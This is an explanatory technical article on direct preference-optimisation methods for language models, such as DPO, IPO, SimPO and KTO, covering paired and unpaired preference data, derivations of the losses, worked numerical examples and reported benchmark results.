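# DPO, SimPO, KTO and related methods on paired and unpaired preference data

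## Preference data, reference models and what pairing means

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its relatives are methods for training a language model on judgements about its answers. A judgement can be a comparison (this answer is better than that one) or a verdict on a single answer (this answer is good), and it can come from a person or another AI model. Developers use these methods late in building a chat assistant, after the model has learned to predict text and has trained on examples of helpful answers. An older approach trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict the judgements, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO and its relatives instead use the judgements directly in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. They are reward-model-free in the sense that the training loop contains no reward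 model.

DPO, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) need two answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other, while Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) need only single answers marked good or bad. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the effects of everything that belongs to the prompt, such as its topic, its difficulty and how generously people grade answers to it. A method without pairs has to account for these effects in some other way.

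### The probability of an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To get the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and on the tokens before it, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Such products get tiny very fast, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

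log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 has a probability of 1/16 and a log-probability of about −2.8. The log-probability is never above zero, and nearly every added token lowers it, so long answers tend to have much lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. The policy here is the language model being trained, written π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable weights.

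Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before any preference training. It minimises −log π_θ(y|x) on prompts with good example answers, which makes the tokens of those answers more probable. Because SFT only imitates its examples, it cannot use bad answers, and somebody has to write the good ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. It also gives an example of where imitating human text falls short. A model should know about a misconception that half the public holds, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its replies.

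### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about where they come from. Most of this literature takes it from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

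If two answers have equal rewards, the labeller picks each one half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the labeller picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, the labeller picks it 95% of the time.

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1. Adding an amount f(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x therefore changes no predicted comparison, even if the amount differs between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a term, and they prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy under the training objective described below. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether one prompt has better answers overall than another, but training does not require this information.

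Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, hold that real preferences violate two of the model's assumptions: that preferences depend only on differences in reward, and that they are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. A person's preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons, and labellers also disagree with each other. DPO nevertheless inherits the model from the earlier RLHF pipeline.

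### The older pipeline: a reward model and reinforcement learning

That pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with an SFT model, which generates two answers to each of many prompts. Labellers pick the one they prefer. Write y_w for the winning answer and y_l for the losing one. A reward model r_φ, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then trains on the loss

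−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

which is the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice, turned into something to minimise. After that the policy itself trains, to maximise

average of r_φ(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The average is over prompts from the data and answers that the policy generates. The second term penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. This difference is called the log-ratio of an answer, and it measures how much more likely the policy makes the answer than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale. A larger β makes the penalty stronger.

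The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only on such answers, so a policy that moves too far from them will produce answers that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the best policy for a given reward model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds that maximising reward alone can make the model's output ungrammatical.

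Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the objective through the generated answers. They usually optimise it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the policy, scores them and raises the probability of those that scored well. The sampling makes PPO slow, and training is often unstable. PPO also uses a lot of memory. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) count four components that have to be loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function that estimates future reward.

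In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert divides the pipeline into three steps (collecting preference pairs, training a reward model, and optimising the policy against it) and describes DPO as merging the last two into one loss that resembles supervised training. He recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models described as aligned had only gone through SFT. It then took until about the autumn for people to find data and settings that made DPO work.

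DPO does not use a separate reward model, but it still uses a reference model. When the original SFT model is not available for this role, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers. In Raheja and Pochhi's comparison, DPO, IPO and KTO use a reference model, while SimPO and ORPO do not. Methods that do not use one are called reference-free, so DPO is reward-model-free but not reference-free.

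### Paired and unpaired data

A paired record holds one prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. An unpaired record holds one prompt, one answer and a label. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation of the company's widely used training library TRL, has a minimal sample of each:

```
paired:    prompt "The sky is" | chosen " blue." | rejected " green."
unpaired:  prompt "The sky is" | completion " blue." | label True
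```

Pairs have to be collected deliberately, by generating at least two answers to a prompt and having a person or an AI judge choose among them. Unpaired labels can be a by-product of ordinary use, when people click thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply in a product. They can also come from ratings, with everything above a cut-off counted as good and everything below it as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preferences. They designed KTO for this reason, hoping that volume would make up for a weaker signal.

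In a product log, the good and bad answers usually belong to different prompts, and perhaps to different kinds of prompt. Jung and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a deployed model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up data would consist mostly of writing requests and its thumbs-down data mostly of coding requests. A thumbs-down would then partly reflect that the prompt was a coding request, and nothing in the log separates this from the quality of the answer. In a paired dataset, every prompt has exactly one chosen and one rejected answer, so the topic alone can't predict the label.

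Pairs are easy to convert to single labels by marking each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad, so n pairs become 2n labelled answers. The worked example in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* turns two pairs into four rows, and the KTO trainer in the same library does the conversion automatically when it receives paired data. The labels are only approximate, because the labeller only compared the two answers, and both may be excellent or both wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their own use of this conversion naive and suggest that a more careful one would probably work better.

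Unpaired data cannot in general be converted to paired data, and Hugging Face's conversion table marks this conversion "N/A". A pair needs a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and a log with one answer per prompt contains no pairs. If two answers to a prompt both have a thumbs up, the labels do not show which is better. A few prompts may have one answer of each kind, and those answers can be paired, but the rest of the data must be discarded.

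### Datasets and tests

Most of the preference data in experiments on these methods comes from four datasets. UltraFeedback contains answers from several language models to a wide range of instructions, with AI-generated ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The raw data is neither paired nor labelled good and bad, so researchers convert it to suit their method. Jung and colleagues, for instance, use a version with chosen and rejected answers in one experiment, and in another they count a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. Anthropic-HH consists of human choices between two assistant replies, made for helpfulness or harmlessness. Reddit TL;DR is a summarisation dataset of Reddit posts, with human preferences between summaries. OpenAssistant contains conversations written and ranked by many volunteers, whose preferences do not always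 agree.

Three tests also recur. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The usual measure is the length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons the model wins after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses more demanding prompts. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems with definite right answers, so its scores don't depend on a judge's preferences.

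### The form of the loss

Whether the data is paired is a separate question from whether the loss is pairwise, though the literature often conflates the two. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers. It falls when the gap widens, even if both scores drop. A pointwise loss treats each answer separately, pushing the scores of good answers up and those of bad answers down. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) classifies eight methods this way, all of them trained on paired data. It lists DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as pairwise, and Anchored Preference Optimization Zero (APO-Zero), Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) as pointwise.

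A method can therefore have pairs without comparing the answers in them. Methods can also compare answers that are not paired. Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) compares preferred and less-preferred answers across different prompts, and Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) compares the distribution of good answers with that of bad answers. The table classifies each method by its usual data and its loss.

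| | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Paired data** | DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, CPO | APO-Zero, NCA, ASFT, Cal-DPO |
| **Unpaired data** | RPO, AOT | KTO, BCO, unpaired APO-Zero |

Cal-DPO belongs in two cells because the loss that Gorbatovski and colleagues give for it has both pairwise and pointwise terms. The losses of ORPO and CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) are pairwise except for an SFT term on the chosen answer. APO-Zero appears twice because each of its terms contains only one answer, so it doesn't require paired answers. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* offers an unpaired variant of it as an alternative to the KTO loss.

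Suppose the score of every answer to prompt x contains an extra amount f(x). This amount cancels completely only in the top left cell, where the data is paired and the loss is pairwise, because the loss subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If a pairwise loss compares answers to two different prompts, x₁ and x₂, the difference f(x₁) − f(x₂) remains. A pointwise loss never subtracts one answer's score from another's, so f(x) stays in every term, and pairing the data only ensures that it affects a good and a bad answer alike.

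### A running example

One pair of answers will serve to compare the methods. Both answer the same prompt, and the policy is partway through preference training.

| | Tokens | log π_θ | log π_ref | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 50 | −60 | −65 | +5 |
| Rejected answer | 20 | −22 | −24 | +2 |

The policy gives the rejected answer a much higher log-probability than the chosen one, −22 against −60, largely because the rejected answer is shorter. The log-ratios instead favour the chosen answer, which the policy makes about 148 times as likely as the reference model does (e⁵), compared with about 7 times for the rejected answer (e²). Both log-ratios started at zero because the policy began as a copy of the reference model, so training has so far raised the probability of both answers, including the one it should discourage. A pairwise loss built on log-ratios uses the difference,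 5 − 2 = 3, so any amount common to both answers cancels. A pointwise loss uses the +2 by itself, and whether +2 is high or low for an answer to this prompt depends on the loss's baseline.

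## DPO and IPO: two answers to one prompt, measured against a reference model

DPO's loss follows from the objective that the older pipeline optimises with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used that objective's exact solution to replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with probabilities from the policy and the reference model.

### From the best policy to the reward

For a single prompt x and a reward function r, with the KL penalty written out, the policy should maximise the average, over its own answers, of

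r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log π(y|x) − log[π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)].

The expression in square brackets is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products generally don't add up to 1 over all answers, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

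and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, if the policy can be any distribution. π* reweights the reference model's answers by their reward, more steeply when β is smaller.

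This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²³⁵ answers of 50 tokens alone. But one can also read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward of an answer is β times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

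Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Then Z(x) = 0.5 · e + 0.5 · 1 = 1.86, and the best policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Their log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and log Z(x) is 0.62. Adding 0.62 to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

### Why the answers must share a prompt

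When the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

Nobody has to compute the sum over 10²³⁵ answers. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and maximises the probability of the recorded choices, which gives the loss

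−log σ(β · [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l]).

If the answers belong to different prompts x₁ and x₂, the difference between their rewards is

β · [log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂] + β · [log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)],

and the second bracket stays. To see how much damage it can do, add a second prompt to the toy case, with the same reference probabilities but rewards of 3 and 2. Both rewards are 2 higher than before, so the best policy and the log-ratios are unchanged, and only log Z rises, from 0.62 to 2.62. Now compare the better answer to the first prompt, with reward 1, and the worse answer to the second, with reward 2. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first answer a 27% chance of winning. The log-ratios alone are 0.38 and −0.62, which would give it a 73% chance. The missing amount is log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂) = −2, and nothing in the two log-ratios reveals it.

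This is why DPO's derivation needs paired data. One can still compute the loss on answers to different prompts, but the result is no longer a Bradley–Terry probability. *Relative Preference Optimization* (RPO, 2024) describes the same-prompt requirement as a limit on where DPO applies. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for complete rankings of more than two answers to one prompt, and Z(x) cancels there too.

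Dropping log Z(x) does not limit which preferences DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, then among all reward functions that differ only by a prompt-specific amount, exactly one equals β times a log-ratio, namely the one for which Z(x) is 1. In the toy case, this function assigns 0.38 and −0.62 to each prompt's two answers, although the second prompt's answers have higher rewards. DPO's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, can thus rank answers to one prompt, but a value of 0.38 alone doesn't show whether an answer is good.

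The derivation describes the optimal policy, not one still in training. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, so the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has drifted during training. The optimum also depends on the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO shifts the reference model's probability towards answers that are more common among the chosen ones than among the rejected ones. Depending on how the developers collected the pairs, the resulting policy can be very different from RLHF's.

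### The loss and its gradient

DPO needs four log-probabilities per pair, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each answer. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the running example's log-ratios of +5 and +2 give implicit rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, a margin of 0.3. The predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554. At the start of training, every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

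*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the β in this loss also multiplies the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. In DPO, a margin of 1 gives the preferred response a predicted 73% chance of winning. Reaching that margin takes a gap of 10 between the log-ratios at β = 0.1, but only 2 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit the same preferences while staying closer to the reference model.

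Training changes the weights θ in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply, the negative of the gradient. Writing r_w and r_l for the two implicit rewards, the gradient for one pair is

−β · σ(r_l − r_w) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

The term in brackets gives the direction of the step, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between their implicit rewards, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. The factor σ(r_l − r_w) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step, making it larger for pairs the implicit rewards put in the wrong order and smaller as the order becomes more clearly right. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.426 in the running example. It is 0.95 for a pair in the wrong order by a margin of 3, and 0.05 for a pair in the right order by the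 same margin.

The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight. Without it, every step would follow the same rule, raising the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues tested this unweighted version, an older method called unlikelihood training, as a baseline. Its summaries of Reddit posts repeated the word "when" over and over.

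It is unclear whether the wrongly ordered pairs deserve the most weight. *FocalPO* (2025) proposes a loss that gives the most weight to pairs with a margin near zero and less to pairs on either side, including those where the implicit rewards strongly contradict the label. Some pairs are also hard to reorder mainly because of the reference model rather than their labels. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examines how often the policy itself gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It proves that DPO's loss can fall a long way without improving this measure, because the policy must first offset the reference model's log-probability gap. In the running example, the reference model's log-probabilities are −65 for the chosen answer and −24 for the rejected one, a gap of 41 in favour of the rejected answer. To reverse the order,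 the policy would need a gap of more than 41 between the log-ratios, and by then the loss would be below 0.017. Much of the 41 comes from the difference in length, so leaving the order unchanged is not a serious failure. Still, a low DPO loss doesn't mean that the policy has become more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations, formed all six possible pairs and used the classifier to pick the winner of each pair. They then plotted the true reward against the KL divergence from the reference model, over 22 training runs of several methods. DPO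 reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same objective, so the difference reflects how well each one optimises it.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, where GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at sampling temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the untuned base model, while DPO declined much less. In direct comparisons, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The judges agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other, roughly two thirds of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written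 summaries and PPO 26%.

The third task used single-turn dialogues from Anthropic-HH and the model Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the dataset's human-preferred answers. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on those answers. It matched or beat a procedure that uses much more computation, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. The researchers found no settings at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned Pythia model, so they used the 128-sample procedure as a rough stand-in for PPO. The dialogue result is therefore weaker evidence against PPO than the results from the other two tasks.

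These results strongly supported a method that needed almost no tuning, but the paper left open whether they would hold for much larger models. It also left open whether a slight decline late in the dialogue training was a sign of over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse.

### When one answer always wins

A few months later, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind identified a reason to expect such trouble in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. When one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can only produce a probability of exactly 1 if the difference between their rewards is infinite. The formula for π* then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

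Real preferences are rarely that clear-cut, but the data can make them look so. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, three independent labellers will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. If a dataset recorded the true split of 80 to 20, DPO's loss at β = 0.1 would be lowest at a gap of 13.9 between the log-ratios. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 10 to 0.007 at a gap of 50, and never reaches zero. Changing β changes how large a gap produces a given loss, but doesn't limit the gap.

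Azar and colleagues suggest that the older pipeline suffers less from this because its reward model underfits the preference labels. Regularisation keeps the reward differences finite and smaller than the labels imply, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this accidental protection. Developers can limit the gap in practice by stopping training early, but then the distance from the reference model depends partly on the number of training steps, when β was supposed to control it.

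### IPO: a target for the gap

Azar and colleagues base their remedy on a general objective, in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty. Here p is the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the distribution that produced the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. This function grows without limit as p approaches 1, so raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, which makes little sense for a chat assistant.

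IPO instead uses Ψ(p) = p, the identity function that gives the method its name. The policy maximises its probability of winning minus the KL penalty. Since that probability cannot exceed 1, even unanimous labels cannot overwhelm the penalty. IPO also doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, so an answer has a well-defined average chance of winning even if preferences are cyclic, though that average depends on which answers it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's best policy as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and how the compared answers were sampled.

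The best policy again has the form of the reference model times an exponential factor, divided by a sum over all answers. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels this sum, just as it cancels Z(x) in DPO, and leaves an equation for the gap between their log-ratios:

gap = (average chance of y winning − average chance of y′ winning) / β.

Azar and colleagues turn this equation into a loss by using each recorded comparison twice. With the chosen answer first, the label is 1 and the target for the gap is 1/β. With the rejected answer first, the label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

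(log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The running example has a gap of 3, so its loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. A gap of 7 would have the same loss, but training would then push the two log-ratios closer together, which DPO never does.

The scale of the loss varies between publications. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies the log-ratios by β first and sets the target at 1/2, so the loss in the example is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04 and the minimum is still at a gap of 5. Raheja and Pochhi's survey also multiplies by β but gives a target of 1, which corresponds to a gap of 10, twice the original target.

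The table compares the losses for a single pair at β = 0.1, with IPO in its original scale.

| Gap between log-ratios | DPO loss | DPO weight | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 225 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 25 |
| 3 (running example) | 0.554 | 0.426 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 2,025 |

IPO's squared loss can give mislabelled pairs a very large weight. DPO's weight never exceeds 1, but IPO's grows in proportion to a pair's distance from the target, which is large when the policy confidently prefers the rejected answer. IPO also sets the same target for every pair with one label, whether the chosen answer was slightly or vastly better. The best gap would be smaller only if a pair had repeated labels that disagreed. An 80 to 20 split, for example, would lower it from 5 to 3.

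Azar and colleagues checked the theory on problems with no prompts and a few possible answers. With two answers, one of which always wins, and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5, DPO gives the winner a probability of 1 for every β. IPO gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 for β = 0.1, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.51 for β = 10. They also trained small policies on three clearly ranked answers, with one recorded comparison for each pair. DPO again put all the probability on the top answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. They think the opposite case is more common in real data, with an answer that appears only once or twice and happens to lose every time. DPO drives that answer's probability to zero despite the small number of comparisons.

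None of these tests involved a language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It found over-optimisation at all three sizes for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches a set margin. So limiting the gap isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation. One likely reason is that IPO's target applies only to the two recorded answers. The policy can match that target exactly on every training pair and still move probability towards answers that aren't in the data.

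## SimPO, ORPO and CPO: two answers to one prompt, without a reference model

DPO and IPO score an answer by how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This requires a second model and two extra log-probabilities per pair. Three methods from 2024, SimPO, ORPO and CPO, use only the policy's own probabilities. They still need paired data, because each loss subtracts one answer's score from that of another answer to the same prompt.

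### SimPO's loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the reward of an answer as β times its average log-probability per token:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ).

The constant γ is the target margin. DPO's loss is 0.693 when the two answers have equal scores, whereas SimPO's loss falls to 0.693 only when the chosen answer's score is higher by γ.

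In the running example, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −60 over 50 tokens, an average of −1.2 per token. The rejected answer has −22 over 20 tokens, an average of −1.1. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the rewards are −2.4 and −2.2. Subtracting the margin γ from their difference of −0.2 gives −0.7, so the loss is −log σ(−0.7) = 1.103.

SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO's usual 0.1 because averages differ far less than sums do. Here the averages are 0.1 apart, while the log-ratios are 3 apart. At β = 2, a margin γ of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 per token, so the typical token of the chosen answer has to be about 1.28 times as probable as that of the rejected one (e^0.25). SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond γ, though more slowly, so the margin doesn't limit the gap as IPO's target does.

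SimPO's gradient differs from DPO's in two ways. Its weight, σ(r_l − r_w + γ), doesn't use a reference model and is 0.67 in the example, compared with 0.426 for DPO. SimPO also divides each answer's part of the gradient by the answer's length, so the 50 tokens of the chosen answer together count as much as the 20 tokens of the rejected one. In DPO every token counts equally, so a long answer can dominate the step.

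### Why DPO and SimPO rank the example differently

DPO gives the chosen answer the higher implicit reward, 0.5 against 0.2, and SimPO gives it the lower one. Meng and colleagues rearrange DPO's loss in a way that helps to explain this. The quantity inside its σ is

β · [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] − β · [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

The second term plays the role of γ in SimPO's loss, so DPO also has a margin, but the reference model sets it separately for each pair. At β = 0.1, this margin is −4.1 in the running example, and the first term is −3.8. The policy still strongly favours the rejected answer, but slightly less than the reference model did, so DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked. SimPO requires a lead of 0.5 on every pair, whatever the model's starting point.

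The two methods also treat length differently. The reference model's averages are −1.3 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one, so training has raised both by 0.1 per token. The chosen answer has the larger log-ratio only because the log-ratio sums this increase over 50 tokens for the chosen answer and 20 for the rejected one.

Meng and colleagues want the training reward to match the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be roughly an answer's average log-probability per token. Generation doesn't use a reference model. DPO's reward often ranks answers differently from this average. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability times a positive constant, so the two rankings always match.

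It isn't clear how much this matters in ordinary use. Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and ranks them, commonly uses the average. Sampling draws one token at a time and never compares the averages of whole answers, and Meng and colleagues used sampling for AlpacaEval 2. The argument is a reason to try SimPO, but only experiments can show whether its answers are better.

### The SimPO experiments of 2024

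Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using two setups for each model. In the "Base" setup, they fine-tuned the raw model on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, then ran preference training on UltraFeedback with its existing AI-generated labels. In the "Instruct" setup, they started from the developers' released chat model and made new pairs. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a separately trained reward model that ranks answers, scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, so all the labels in the Instruct experiments came from a reward model, even though SimPO doesn't use one in its training loop.

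The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 or 12.3 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

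(The paper gives two different figures for CPO on Llama-3-Base.)

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and the individual win rates had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points. In every column it also beat the best of the other methods, usually R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty), by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Results on Arena-Hard were less uniform. SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base but by only 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, where the confidence intervals overlap. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO beat SimPO, 22.6% to 21.0%. Meng and colleagues point out that CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average and that Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

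Tuning may account for part of SimPO's lead. Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method, which many earlier comparisons had not done. But the values they list allow twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues later tuned the methods in a common setup and found none that clearly beat DPO.

The source of the labels mattered more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. When Meng and colleagues labeled the Llama-3-Instruct preference data with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM, SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7% and DPO's from 40.3% to 48.2%. Without the length correction, the two methods now tied at 47.5%, so SimPO's advantage in the corrected scores came from its answers being about 11% shorter.

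They also used ArmoRM's labels to train Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model. SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, and DPO raised it to 67.8%. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 59.1% and DPO 58.9%. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, the original model ranked 36th and the SimPO version 25th, the highest rank of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters in September 2024. This is the only result here that doesn't depend on an AI judge, but it doesn't compare SimPO with DPO.

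On eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. DPO can also save this memory by running the reference model in a separate step beforehand.

### Length normalisation and the margin

Meng and colleagues removed each component of SimPO in turn, and later added the same components to DPO. The win rates are again length-controlled.

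| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a margin γ | 15.2 | 23.0 |

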